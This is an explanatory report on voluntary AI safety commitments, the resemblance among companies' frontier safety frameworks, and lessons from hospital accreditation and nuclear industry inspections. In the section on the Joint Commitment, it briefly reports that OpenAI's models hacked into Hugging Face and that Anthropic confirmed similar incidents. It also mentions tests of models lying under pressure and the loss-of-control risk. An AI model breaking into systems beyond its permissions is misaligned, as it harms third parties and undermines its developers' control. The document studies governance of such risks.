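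A large safety budget is the weakest evidence that written commitments have changed conduct, because a company can spend a lot on staff who never affect a release. Comparing the budget with the commitments in the company's framework is more useful. If a developer commits to having experts test every major model for dangerous biological abilities, it needs enough experts and computing time to do this on its release schedule. If it plans six releases a year and can test only two models properly, it will have to delay releases or break the commitment. Outsiders can also see whether the company cuts the budget when legislators postpone the rule that prompted it.

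Authority to stop a launch is better evidence that a written commitment changes conduct. A framework should name the people who have this authority and anyone who can overrule them. Those who can stop a launch also need test results early enough to act, and some protection if they delay a profitable product. A safety chief who can formally block a release but reports to the executive responsible for meeting its deadline may rarely use that power. If someone overrules the safety chief, a written record of the reasons makes it harder to claim later that nobody objected.

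The strongest evidence that a written commitment changes conduct is a record of reviewers refusing to approve models, especially when the refusals cost the company money. Delaying a model after announcing its release date is stronger evidence than canceling one that nobody planned to sell, which costs almost nothing. A record with no refusals is hard to interpret, because the developer may have built only safe models or may have approved everything. The record should therefore also include cases where reviewers approved a model only after changes, with test results from before and after.

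Outsiders need access to data to check whether written commitments change conduct. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because federal law required both members and non-members to report their emissions. With only the self-assessments that members sent to their association, the researchers would have had no comparison group and no independent measure of pollution. Studying AI frameworks the same way would require test results, incident reports and release decisions from several developers, including some without a framework.

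## What signatories of voluntary AI commitments did

Researchers don't yet have data like this on AI developers. To check whether companies have kept a promise to a government, they mostly have to rely on what the companies publish about themselves. The most thorough attempt covers eight commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023.

### How a pledge is made

Governments usually propose the text of a pledge, but companies can refuse to sign, so the terms have to be acceptable to them. In 2023, the White House set out its commitments in a three-page document. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July, eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in 2024. Among other things, they promised to have experts attack their models to find dangerous abilities (red-teaming), to protect unreleased model weights, and to reward outsiders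 who reported flaws. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force.

Signing benefits a company immediately because its chief executive appears beside the president. The work comes later, and the company largely decides how much of it to do. There are also better reasons for voluntary measures. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that companies can try different ways of meeting a goal and follow similar practices in countries with different legal systems.

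The 2023 text left many points unclear, including which models it covered. In July, the commitments applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Read literally, this wording exempted the models of any company that always stayed slightly behind the leader. In September, the White House changed it to models more powerful than the company's own best one. The new wording covered companies behind the leader, but still excluded smaller models and everything already on the market.

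The White House also didn't define what would count as keeping the promises. For example, companies committed to "empowering trust and safety teams", which could mean a bigger budget, a veto over releases or just a memo expressing support. All the signatories made essentially the same promises, so some companies that mostly don't develop models promised to protect model weights.

Nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept their commitments, and only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything. Such a lack of enforcement is normal for soft law. *A Global Perspective of Soft Law Programs for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Gutierrez and Marchant, 2021) covers 634 programs from before 2020, only about 30% of which publicly mentioned any means of enforcement.

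### What 16 companies could show

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the pledge. The commitment on model weights became three indicators: whether a company kept the weights in a secure environment, whether it had a program to detect insider threats, and whether it gave access only to staff who needed it. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only material the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. That is a fair amount of disagreement for yes-or-no questions, and the researchers attribute much of it to the vague wording of the commitments.

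The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated images and sound | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
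| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Model weight security | 17% or 23% |

Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated images and sound, partly because half of them don't make models that generate such content and so passed all four indicators automatically. That alone added 13 percentage points to each of their overall scores. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%, which was still higher than the average for any other commitment. But six of these eight help run C2PA, an industry group founded in 2021 to develop a standard for recording where content comes from, so much of this work was probably under way before the pledge.

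For model weight security, the paper gives two averages because it lists Palantir among the companies that scored zero but gives it full marks in its table of scores. Whichever score is correct, at least ten of the 16 companies had published nothing that met any of the three indicators. This is hard to interpret because describing defenses in detail also helps thieves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they note that at least one company met each indicator, so the others could probably disclose more.

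The low score for rewarding outsiders is stronger evidence of inaction, because a reward works only if people know about it. Eight companies scored zero. Public reporting is also fairly easy to judge, since the commitment is to publish. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which helps sell the models, but only five reported safety evaluations.

Companies also did better at joining forums than at sharing information. All the signatories got credit for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the institute test their models. Only Google and Inflection could show that they had empowered their trust and safety teams, partly by making safety assessments part of launch preparations.

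These scores may understate what a company did if it disclosed little about strong safeguards, or overstate it if the company announced a program it barely carried out. The researchers also gave credit for useful steps even when a company's other actions worked against them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

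The study also can't show what the pledge caused, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and includes no companies that refused to sign. Part of the search covered company actions since the beginning of 2023, so companies may have received some credit for work they did before signing. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%, even though both groups had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fit the commitments better. As with Responsible Care in the chemical industry, companies chose whether to join, so high scores among early signatories are weak evidence that the pledge worked.

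### Promises with a deadline

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Nine of them had also signed the White House pledge. The new signatories included xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu. This time, the companies promised a specific document, a safety framework, which they would publish before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, they would define the level at which a model's risks became intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

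At least ten of the 16 had published something by the end of the Paris summit.

| When the first version appeared | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google (May 2024) |
| Later in 2024 | Naver |
| February 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI (a draft) |

The Seoul pledge can't have caused the first three frameworks. It probably affected the timing of the February group, since six companies are unlikely to have finished in the same few weeks by coincidence. Websites rushed to update their privacy policies in a similar way before the GDPR applied, but they faced large fines. The Seoul signatories risked only embarrassment at a summit, which was apparently enough to make most of them publish a document.

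The commitment was less effective at getting the document finished. xAI's draft applied only to future models not yet in development, and the company missed its own three-month target for publishing a revised version. The final version came out in August 2025. Publication also doesn't show whether companies kept the harder promise to hold back a model whose risks were too high.

The EU AI Pact, which the European Commission opened for signature in September 2024, is closer to pure anticipatory compliance. More than 100 companies promised to start implementing the AI Act before most of it applied. Their three core pledges were to adopt a strategy for governing AI and complying with the Act, identify which of their systems were likely to count as high-risk, and teach their staff about AI. More than half made further pledges, such as ensuring human oversight or labeling AI-generated content.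 The pledges were not legally binding. Apple and Meta were not among the first signatories.

There is much less evidence on whether the Pact's signatories did what they promised, but the three core pledges were sensible early steps. An inventory of AI systems, for example, stayed useful when legislators postponed the high-risk rules in 2026. The pledges are also modest, because a company can keep all three without changing its products.

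### Testing under an unpublished framework

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave officials 60 days to write a framework for voluntary testing of models before release. The framework is to define which models qualify. Developers can give these models to the government up to 30 days before releasing them to the public. The order explicitly does not create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

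The White House decided not to publish the framework, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Only companies that might take part would see it. On August 4, officials reviewed a draft with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

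Officials may have good reasons to hide some details, such as the exact questions they use to test a model's knowledge of weapons, but these reasons don't obviously apply to which models qualify or what happens when one does badly. A developer that wasn't at the meeting can't prepare for the tests, and members of Congress have less to go on for writing something similar into law. Researchers have no text to turn into indicators, so they can't repeat what Wang and colleagues did for the 2023 commitments.

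Still, the testing may be less voluntary than the order implies. In June, according to Forlini, the government effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by placing export controls on them, then worked with the company to strengthen their security before they became available. The government also worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave the government early access to a model that month. Any developer that saw what happened to Anthropic has a good reason to cooperate.

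It is hard to predict whether this makes the promises more reliable. In Short and Toffel's study, factories were more likely to keep their promises if they were closely monitored and less likely to if they were explicitly threatened. Developers in the testing program face some of both. The threat may matter less here because the government can examine each model itself instead of waiting for the developer to report a problem.

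### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

By late summer, OpenAI had confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic had confirmed three similar incidents. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after meeting with Trump. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Trump published it on Truth Social that day under the title "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using his preferred name for AI in general.

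Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the agreement's four points as covering controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (roughly, whether it does what its developers intend), staff with enough power to stop models from hacking into computer systems, outside assessments, and an independent board committee that reviews the company's progress. The White House did not announce any way to enforce the agreement. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

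Two of the points in the September text address oversight more directly than most of the 2023 pledge, although the text gave no dates. A board committee can overrule a chief executive, which a trust and safety team usually can't, and an outside auditor could notice if a company hadn't put its controls into practice.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on with the administration's AI task force in early December. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for its technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

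The dates make the commitment much easier to check. In February, outsiders should be able to say which companies have an auditor, if the companies name their auditors. But meeting the deadlines wouldn't show that the measures work. Stan noted that no deadline requires the auditors to finish their work. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on December 31, write its own minimum standards in January, hold one board meeting, and release its next model as planned. Each company also seems free to decide what "minimum" means.

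Some signatories will probably have to do more than others to meet the deadlines. Anthropic and OpenAI had already announced arrangements with outside evaluators in October and November, so hiring an auditor may change little for them. If Nvidia or xAI hires one for the first time in December, the pledge is more likely to be the cause. Anyone who later scores the signatories should therefore record what each was already doing in September.

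Other governments have also sought voluntary commitments, with even less detail. In November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The official text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), says that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone. The companies promised to have outside testing done "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

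### Preparing for a law or replacing it

Some people see such pledges as preparation for a law. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that the Joint Commitment was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would do. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering turning the commitment into binding regulation.

Others see the commitments as a replacement for regulation, and some of them approve. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the Joint Commitment in many ways a positive step toward a standard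 for self-regulation, although it left other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejects this approach and thinks that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the harm, as Duball reported.

Some history supports the view that voluntary commitments help prepare for regulation. Companies promised safety frameworks in Seoul in 2024. When the California legislature took up the subject, it could require something that many developers had already produced, and the state can now fine large developers for breaking their frameworks. This doesn't prove that the pledge helped, because legislators might have acted sooner or asked for more if companies had published nothing.

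The replacement view fits federal politics in 2026 better. Trump opposes federal legislation, and the Speaker of the House said that an earlier congressional report on AI had been "rendered obsolete". No federal law was about to pass, so the Joint Commitment didn't stop one, but it could make a later law less likely by reducing public demand. In the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, even shallow promises reduced that demand if the whole industry joined, and the Joint Commitment includes most of the best-known US frontier developers, though not Microsoft or Amazon.

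The same work can also prepare a company for one government's law while helping to replace another's. A developer that hires an auditor by December 31 will have a year's practice before Illinois starts requiring annual audits in 2028. If Congress instead pre-empts state AI laws and offers the Joint Commitment in their place, the developer will have no legal duty to keep its auditor.

A specific pledge is also better preparation for regulation than a vague one. A company that has held a board review and learned which test results the directors needed can build on that work when a law arrives, while one that has promised to protect children without deciding what that involves has to start from the beginning. Wang and colleagues recommend that governments define what evidence would satisfy each commitment, tailor commitments to what each company does, and require regular public reports. A legislature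 would have to settle most of the same questions to write a workable law, so a pledge that follows this advice would prepare companies better than the 2023 one.

Voluntary pledges can outlast binding rules, but this is only a weak point in their favor. The Biden administration's executive order on AI was binding, and the next administration rescinded it, while nobody formally undid the 2023 commitments. The commitments lasted partly because they gave nobody any power that a new president would want to take away. The Joint Commitment faces an earlier test in January 2027, when the companies are due to have minimum standards. If they publish those standards and ask Congress to make them compulsory, that would support the view that they are preparing for regulation, but if they cite the standards as the reason Congress doesn't need to act, they will be forestalling it.

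## Why AI companies' safety frameworks resemble one another

By the end of 2025, twelve AI companies had published frontier safety frameworks, and most of these cover similar topics. The sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, described three ways that organizations in the same field become alike:

1. Governments, or others they depend on, pressure them to adopt a practice.
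2. When they don't know what works, they copy organizations that seem successful.
3. Their staff share professional norms from similar training, professional associations and previous jobs.

A practice can spread in any of these ways even if nobody has shown that it works.

### Pressure, imitation and shared norms

Governments first applied pressure through summits. The UK government published guidance on safety processes shortly before it hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), the commitments companies signed in Seoul in 2024 listed several elements that a framework should include.

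Companies have since had more exact legal wording to follow. In its 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI took its definition of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks almost word for word from the EU's Code of Practice. Its definition of loss of control combines the inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", from the EU code, with a list of crimes that a model might commit on its own (murder, assault, extortion and theft), from California's law. Its figures for severe harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, also closely follow California's. By contrast, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the company's own approach, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

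Companies were copying one another before these laws existed. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and many companies modeled theirs on it, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organization GovAI. More recent documents also share some wording. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, calls its assessment of harmful manipulation exploratory, "subject to further research" and liable to "be substantially changed over time". Six weeks later, OpenAI used the same phrases about the same risk. Both companies may have taken the phrases from a third document, but neither was sure how to assess manipulation, and DiMaggio and Powell would expect organizations to copy one another when they are uncertain.

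Shared norms are harder to trace, but the people who work on frameworks form a fairly small community. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and another former employee founded METR, which introduced the idea of these policies in 2023. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) disclose in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that their organization, SaferAI, helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42. xAI developed a set of biology and chemistry test questions with the biosecurity group SecureBio. Companies also share information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Google DeepMind cites the forum's technical reports as an influence on its framework.

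In AI, these three influences are hard to separate. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already published safety frameworks when governments listed the elements of one in Seoul, so governments were partly asking other companies to copy the leaders. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) now includes extracts from companies' frameworks alongside the relevant passages of the EU code and California's law. A company writing its first framework can therefore find its competitors' wording, an evaluator's list of headings and the legal requirements in one document.

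### What the frameworks have in common

In December 2025, METR found that all twelve frameworks described safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a process for updates. Eleven covered the security of model weights, and nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. Nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

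The risks they covered were less uniform. Eleven included biological or chemical weapons, while the exception, the Canadian company Cohere, focused on harms such as malware and discrimination. Six treated automated AI research as a separate risk, but only Google DeepMind and Nvidia covered manipulation. These figures probably make the industry look more uniform than it is, because at least six companies that had promised a framework in Seoul hadn't published one.

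Three leading developers have published new documents since METR's comparison.

| Element | Anthropic (February 2026) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) | OpenAI (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by a model, automated AI research | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control |
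| Thresholds | Safeguards specified only for the next level of ability | "Critical" levels, with lower "tracked" levels for some risks | Three tiers for each risk except manipulation |
| Safeguards | At least the current protections against chemical and biological misuse | A recommended security level for each critical threshold; other safeguards chosen case by case | Chosen to suit the model and how the company releases it |
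| Pausing | No promise to pause | No public release until an internal body accepts the remaining risk | No release while the remaining risk is above an acceptable level |
| Governance | A named officer, with board approval for some risk reports | An unnamed "governance function" | A safety advisory group, with board oversight of major changes |
| Outside review | A yearly check of procedures, and review of some heavily redacted reports | Outside involvement "where appropriate" | Outside experts may give input |

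All three documents cover nearly every heading, but they commit the companies to quite different things. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent assessment, called the company's new governance section thin but described the update as an improvement to the framework overall.

Some provisions that companies now share weaken their frameworks. In the second version of its policy, Anthropic allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same abilities without equivalent protection. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar clause, and Google DeepMind added one in September 2025. Stelling and colleagues point out that when one company lowers its standards, it then lowers the baseline for the others. But Anthropic's current policy also commits it to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and the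 cost is comparable.

### The same threshold in three wordings

Most frameworks have a threshold for models that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon all define theirs by how much help the model gives to people who couldn't easily make such a weapon alone.

| Company | What the model can do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Give novices help that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats" | Tools available in 2021 |
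| Google DeepMind | Give people with low to medium resources "uplift in reference scenarios resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale" | A baseline without generative AI |
| Amazon | Give interactive, expert-level instruction that lets a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon" | Other publicly available research and tools |

A model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, but not through spreading it, would cross OpenAI's threshold. It apparently wouldn't cross Amazon's, which also requires that the novice be able to deploy the weapon. Google DeepMind's framework doesn't describe the scenarios that determine whether the model would cross its threshold.

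The frameworks also use different baselines. Amazon compares a new model with what is already publicly available, so even a dangerous model might never cross its threshold if another company has released one that gives the same help. OpenAI avoids this problem because it compares new models with a fixed baseline of 2021.

xAI's August 2025 framework instead set numerical limits. A model may answer fewer than 5% of restricted questions about biology and chemistry. To address loss of control, the framework required that a model be dishonest less than 50% of the time, before release, on a test of whether models lie under pressure. These limits are much easier to check than whether a model gives "meaningful" help, but a model that lied 49% of the time on the test would meet the second one.

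### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues graded all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the process. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention, 50% on one it covered moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% on one where it met the highest standard. Phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm commitments.

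Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best provision on each criterion from any of the twelve would score 54%, which the researchers call the "peer ceiling".

If the twelve companies had all made the same commitments, the median and the peer ceiling would be equal. The large gap between them suggests that frameworks with similar headings differ a lot in substance. Some of the gap may come from the method, because taking the highest of twelve scores on each criterion favors scores that graders set too high by mistake.

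The gap was widest for governance, where the ceiling was 75% and the median 20%. The figures for risk analysis were 39% and 17%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow good governance practices from older industries but haven't. They also suggest that nobody may yet know how to analyze some AI risks well. If so, companies could improve governance by copying more, but they would need new research to improve risk analysis.

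The researchers concluded that the frameworks are currently more useful for helping companies develop their own risk management than for helping outsiders hold them accountable. Vague wording often makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept a commitment. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

These results have limits. SaferAI's staff helped develop the risk management framework behind the criteria, and G42, which SaferAI had helped, came third with 24%. The researchers describe their standard as aspirational, so a low score doesn't mean a company is doing less than was practical at the time. The scores measure whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is.

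When xAI and Google DeepMind changed their frameworks during the study, the researchers revised some of their scores, and both companies lost points on several criteria. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards. Google DeepMind removed a numerical example from its threshold for faster AI research and replaced the names of its safety councils with a general term. Anthropic's score is for the policy it replaced in February 2026, and the study doesn't cover the newest documents from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The current ranking could therefore be different.

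### NIST's framework as a shared guess

When companies don't know what a regulator will ask for, many turn to the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023. It is voluntary and applies to almost any organization that builds or uses AI. NIST divides the work into four functions:

- Govern: decide who is responsible for risks and how the organization will handle them.
- Map: work out what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it could harm.
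- Measure: test the system and track the risks.
- Manage: decide which risks to deal with first, and act on them.

Following the NIST framework is a fairly safe way to prepare for regulation because the framework is so general that much of the early work should fit almost any AI law. Dorna Moini's prediction that a federal standard would almost certainly refer to NIST may also be partly self-fulfilling. The more companies use the framework, the easier it is for legislators to require it without imposing large new costs.

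Some laws already give companies a reason to use recognized standards. California requires large frontier developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks. But companies can't rely on NIST's framework always having legal force. Colorado's 2024 AI Act treated it as a benchmark, and legislators replaced the act before it took effect.

NIST's framework does little to settle the hardest decisions in frontier AI. It lets each organization decide how much risk to accept and sets no threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. One developer could therefore release a model that another would hold back, even if both followed the framework carefully.

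### Benefits and costs of similarity

Similar frameworks are easier to compare. METR could put twelve of them side by side, and Stelling and colleagues could grade them, because most companies address the same questions. Similarity also makes compliance easier, since OpenAI can use one document to meet the requirements of both California and the EU. It may also set a minimum for what a framework covers. A company with little interest in securing its model weights will probably have to write something about it if eleven others have, and outsiders can then ask whether the company did what it wrote.

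For some safeguards, adoption by every company matters more than excellence at one. Google DeepMind recommends very strong security for models that can fully automate the work of its AI research teams, but stresses that the whole field must adopt it. If five companies have equally capable models and one protects its weights badly, a thief only needs to steal the weights from that company.

However, companies that copy one another can overlook the same things. Nine of the twelve scored 0% on committing to look for previously unknown kinds of risk, and none scored above 10%. OpenAI's first framework included a dedicated effort to find new categories of risk, but the company later dropped it.

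Similarity can also limit how strong frameworks become, because a company with a weak framework can point to several others like it as evidence that it meets the industry's standard. This matters more if a law refers to common industry practice, as California's does in requiring developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices".

Another drawback is lock-in, where an early choice becomes hard to change because other people have built on it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that policymakers who act too early can entrench measures that don't work, but that waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society vulnerable. Williams and Freund don't expect current frameworks to remain adequate and think the industry shouldn't settle on one approach too soon.

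So far, companies have been able to revise their own frameworks. Google DeepMind published four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026, and Anthropic has rewritten its policy substantially. The categories in laws may be harder to change. Anthropic removed nuclear weapons and cyberattacks from its main policy in February 2026, but California's definition of catastrophic risk covers nuclear weapons and some cyberattacks. Anthropic still has to address these in a separate compliance framework, which it had published in December 2025. Keeping two documents, as OpenAI now does too, lets a company change its own approach without breaking the law, but it risks producing a legal document that only the lawyers use.

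### Whether similar documents mean similar practice

Meta and Google DeepMind scored similarly in the study by Stelling and colleagues, at 21% and 20%. Another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to their study's focus on written commitments, since other ratings also consider factors such as safety research and reports on individual models. Two companies can therefore have frameworks of similar quality while outsiders judge their wider safety work very differently.

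xAI's conduct in 2025 suggests that a framework may have little influence on a release. In July, the company released Grok 4 without a model card, a document that describes a model and its test results, although it had committed in its framework to sharing such results. The model's cyber abilities exceeded thresholds in xAI's draft framework. When the final version came out in August, those thresholds were gone. The draft applied only to future models, and xAI may have had other reasons for the change, but removing a threshold just after a model has passed it is a possible sign of symbolic compliance.

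OpenAI's framework seems to have had more effect in August 2026. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the highest cyber threshold in its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, eleven days later, the company was rewriting the framework and strengthening its monitoring, with a computing overhead of about 20%. A company that only wanted to look safe would probably have chosen less demanding measures.

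The threshold may not have been the only cause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the evidence about Astra and the incident in which the company's models hacked Hugging Face as reasons for concern. Rewriting the framework at such a moment could make it stricter or more lenient. In September, OpenAI pointed toward stricter rules in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful results).

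Anthropic's February 2026 policy has no cyber threshold, so an Anthropic model with the same cyber abilities as Astra would not have crossed one. Anthropic might still have responded in much the same way, either under its compliance framework or because its staff were worried.

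## Accreditation and outside audits

Outsiders could judge much better whether a framework affects a developer's decisions if someone independent checked inside the company. Other industries have relied on such checks for decades. The checks usually need four things, which depend on one another like links in a chain. Auditing the accounts of US public companies involves all four:

1. A standard sets out what the company must do. Accounting rules determine, for example, when it can count a sale as revenue.
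2. An auditor checks whether the company has done it.
3. A body that approves auditors checks their work. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The board inspects accounting firms and can bar them from auditing public companies.
4. A company that fails faces a consequence. Without audited accounts, it can lose its stock exchange listing.

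Accreditation is formal recognition by an outside body that an organization or auditor meets a set standard. Hospitals can be accredited, as can firms that certify factories.

Any part of an accreditation or audit system can fail. The standard may cover paperwork when the danger lies elsewhere. Auditors may go easy on a client who pays them and could replace them next year. The auditors themselves may have no oversight, or the penalty may be so severe that nobody wants to impose it.

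Hiring better auditors may achieve little if companies can ignore what the auditors find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a standard covers 80% of the serious problems in an industry, auditors find 70% of the problems it covers, and half of those findings lead to a consequence. Then 28% of serious problems lead to a consequence. If auditors found 90% of the covered problems, that figure would rise only to 36%, but if 90% of findings had a consequence, it would rise to about 50%.

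### Hospitals and Medicare

In 1951, several US medical and hospital associations founded the organization that later became the Joint Commission. Hospitals volunteered for its inspections and paid for them. When Congress created Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people, in 1965, the government needed a way to decide which hospitals could receive its payments. Congress gave the commission's accreditation deemed status, meaning the law treated it as proof that a hospital met Medicare's requirements. Hospitals could ask a state agency to inspect them instead, but most chose accreditation.

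Deemed status made accreditation matter, since few hospitals can manage without Medicare. Congress had written the commission into the statute, so Medicare officials could not withdraw its authority even if it inspected badly. In 2004, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported on 500 accredited hospitals that state inspectors had rechecked. The inspectors found that 157 fell short of Medicare's requirements, and the commission had missed this at 123 of them. Congress ended the commission's special position in 2008, and since 2010 the commission has needed Medicare's approval like any other accreditor.

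The best-known study of whether accreditation helps patients is a 2018 *BMJ* paper by Lam and colleagues. They used the records of about 4.2 million Medicare patients to compare 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies inspected.

| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
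| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' overall rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings met the study's threshold for statistical significance, and the ratings favored the state-inspected hospitals. Patients at hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those at hospitals with a different private accreditor.

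The study compares two kinds of inspection, so it doesn't show how hospitals would do with none. Hospitals also choose which kind they have, and other differences between them could hide a real effect or make one appear where there is none. Still, accreditation isn't a reliable sign that a hospital's patients are more likely to survive than those at a state-inspected hospital. Borrowing a private system worked for a government that needed thousands of inspections quickly, but giving up control over the inspector was its main mistake.

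### Nuclear operators inspecting one another

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran US nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect plants against them. They saw that another accident at any plant might lead the government to close all of them. Joseph Rees's 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, is named for this situation.

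About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant. The team includes people on loan from other operators, who know the work well and take good ideas home. INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and keeps the grades from the public, but Rees describes meetings where it showed them to the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant had to sit among peers who knew about it. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when setting premiums.

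INPO's peer pressure also depends on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can shut a plant down. INPO had criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result. In 1987, the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board of directors that its recovery plan would not work without changes in top management, and senior executives soon left.

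Emergency shutdowns became far rarer at US plants after 1980, but the NRC was also tightening its rules, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from INPO. The system has also missed serious problems. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, neither INPO nor the NRC caught that leaking acid had eaten a hole almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid before workers discovered it in 2002.

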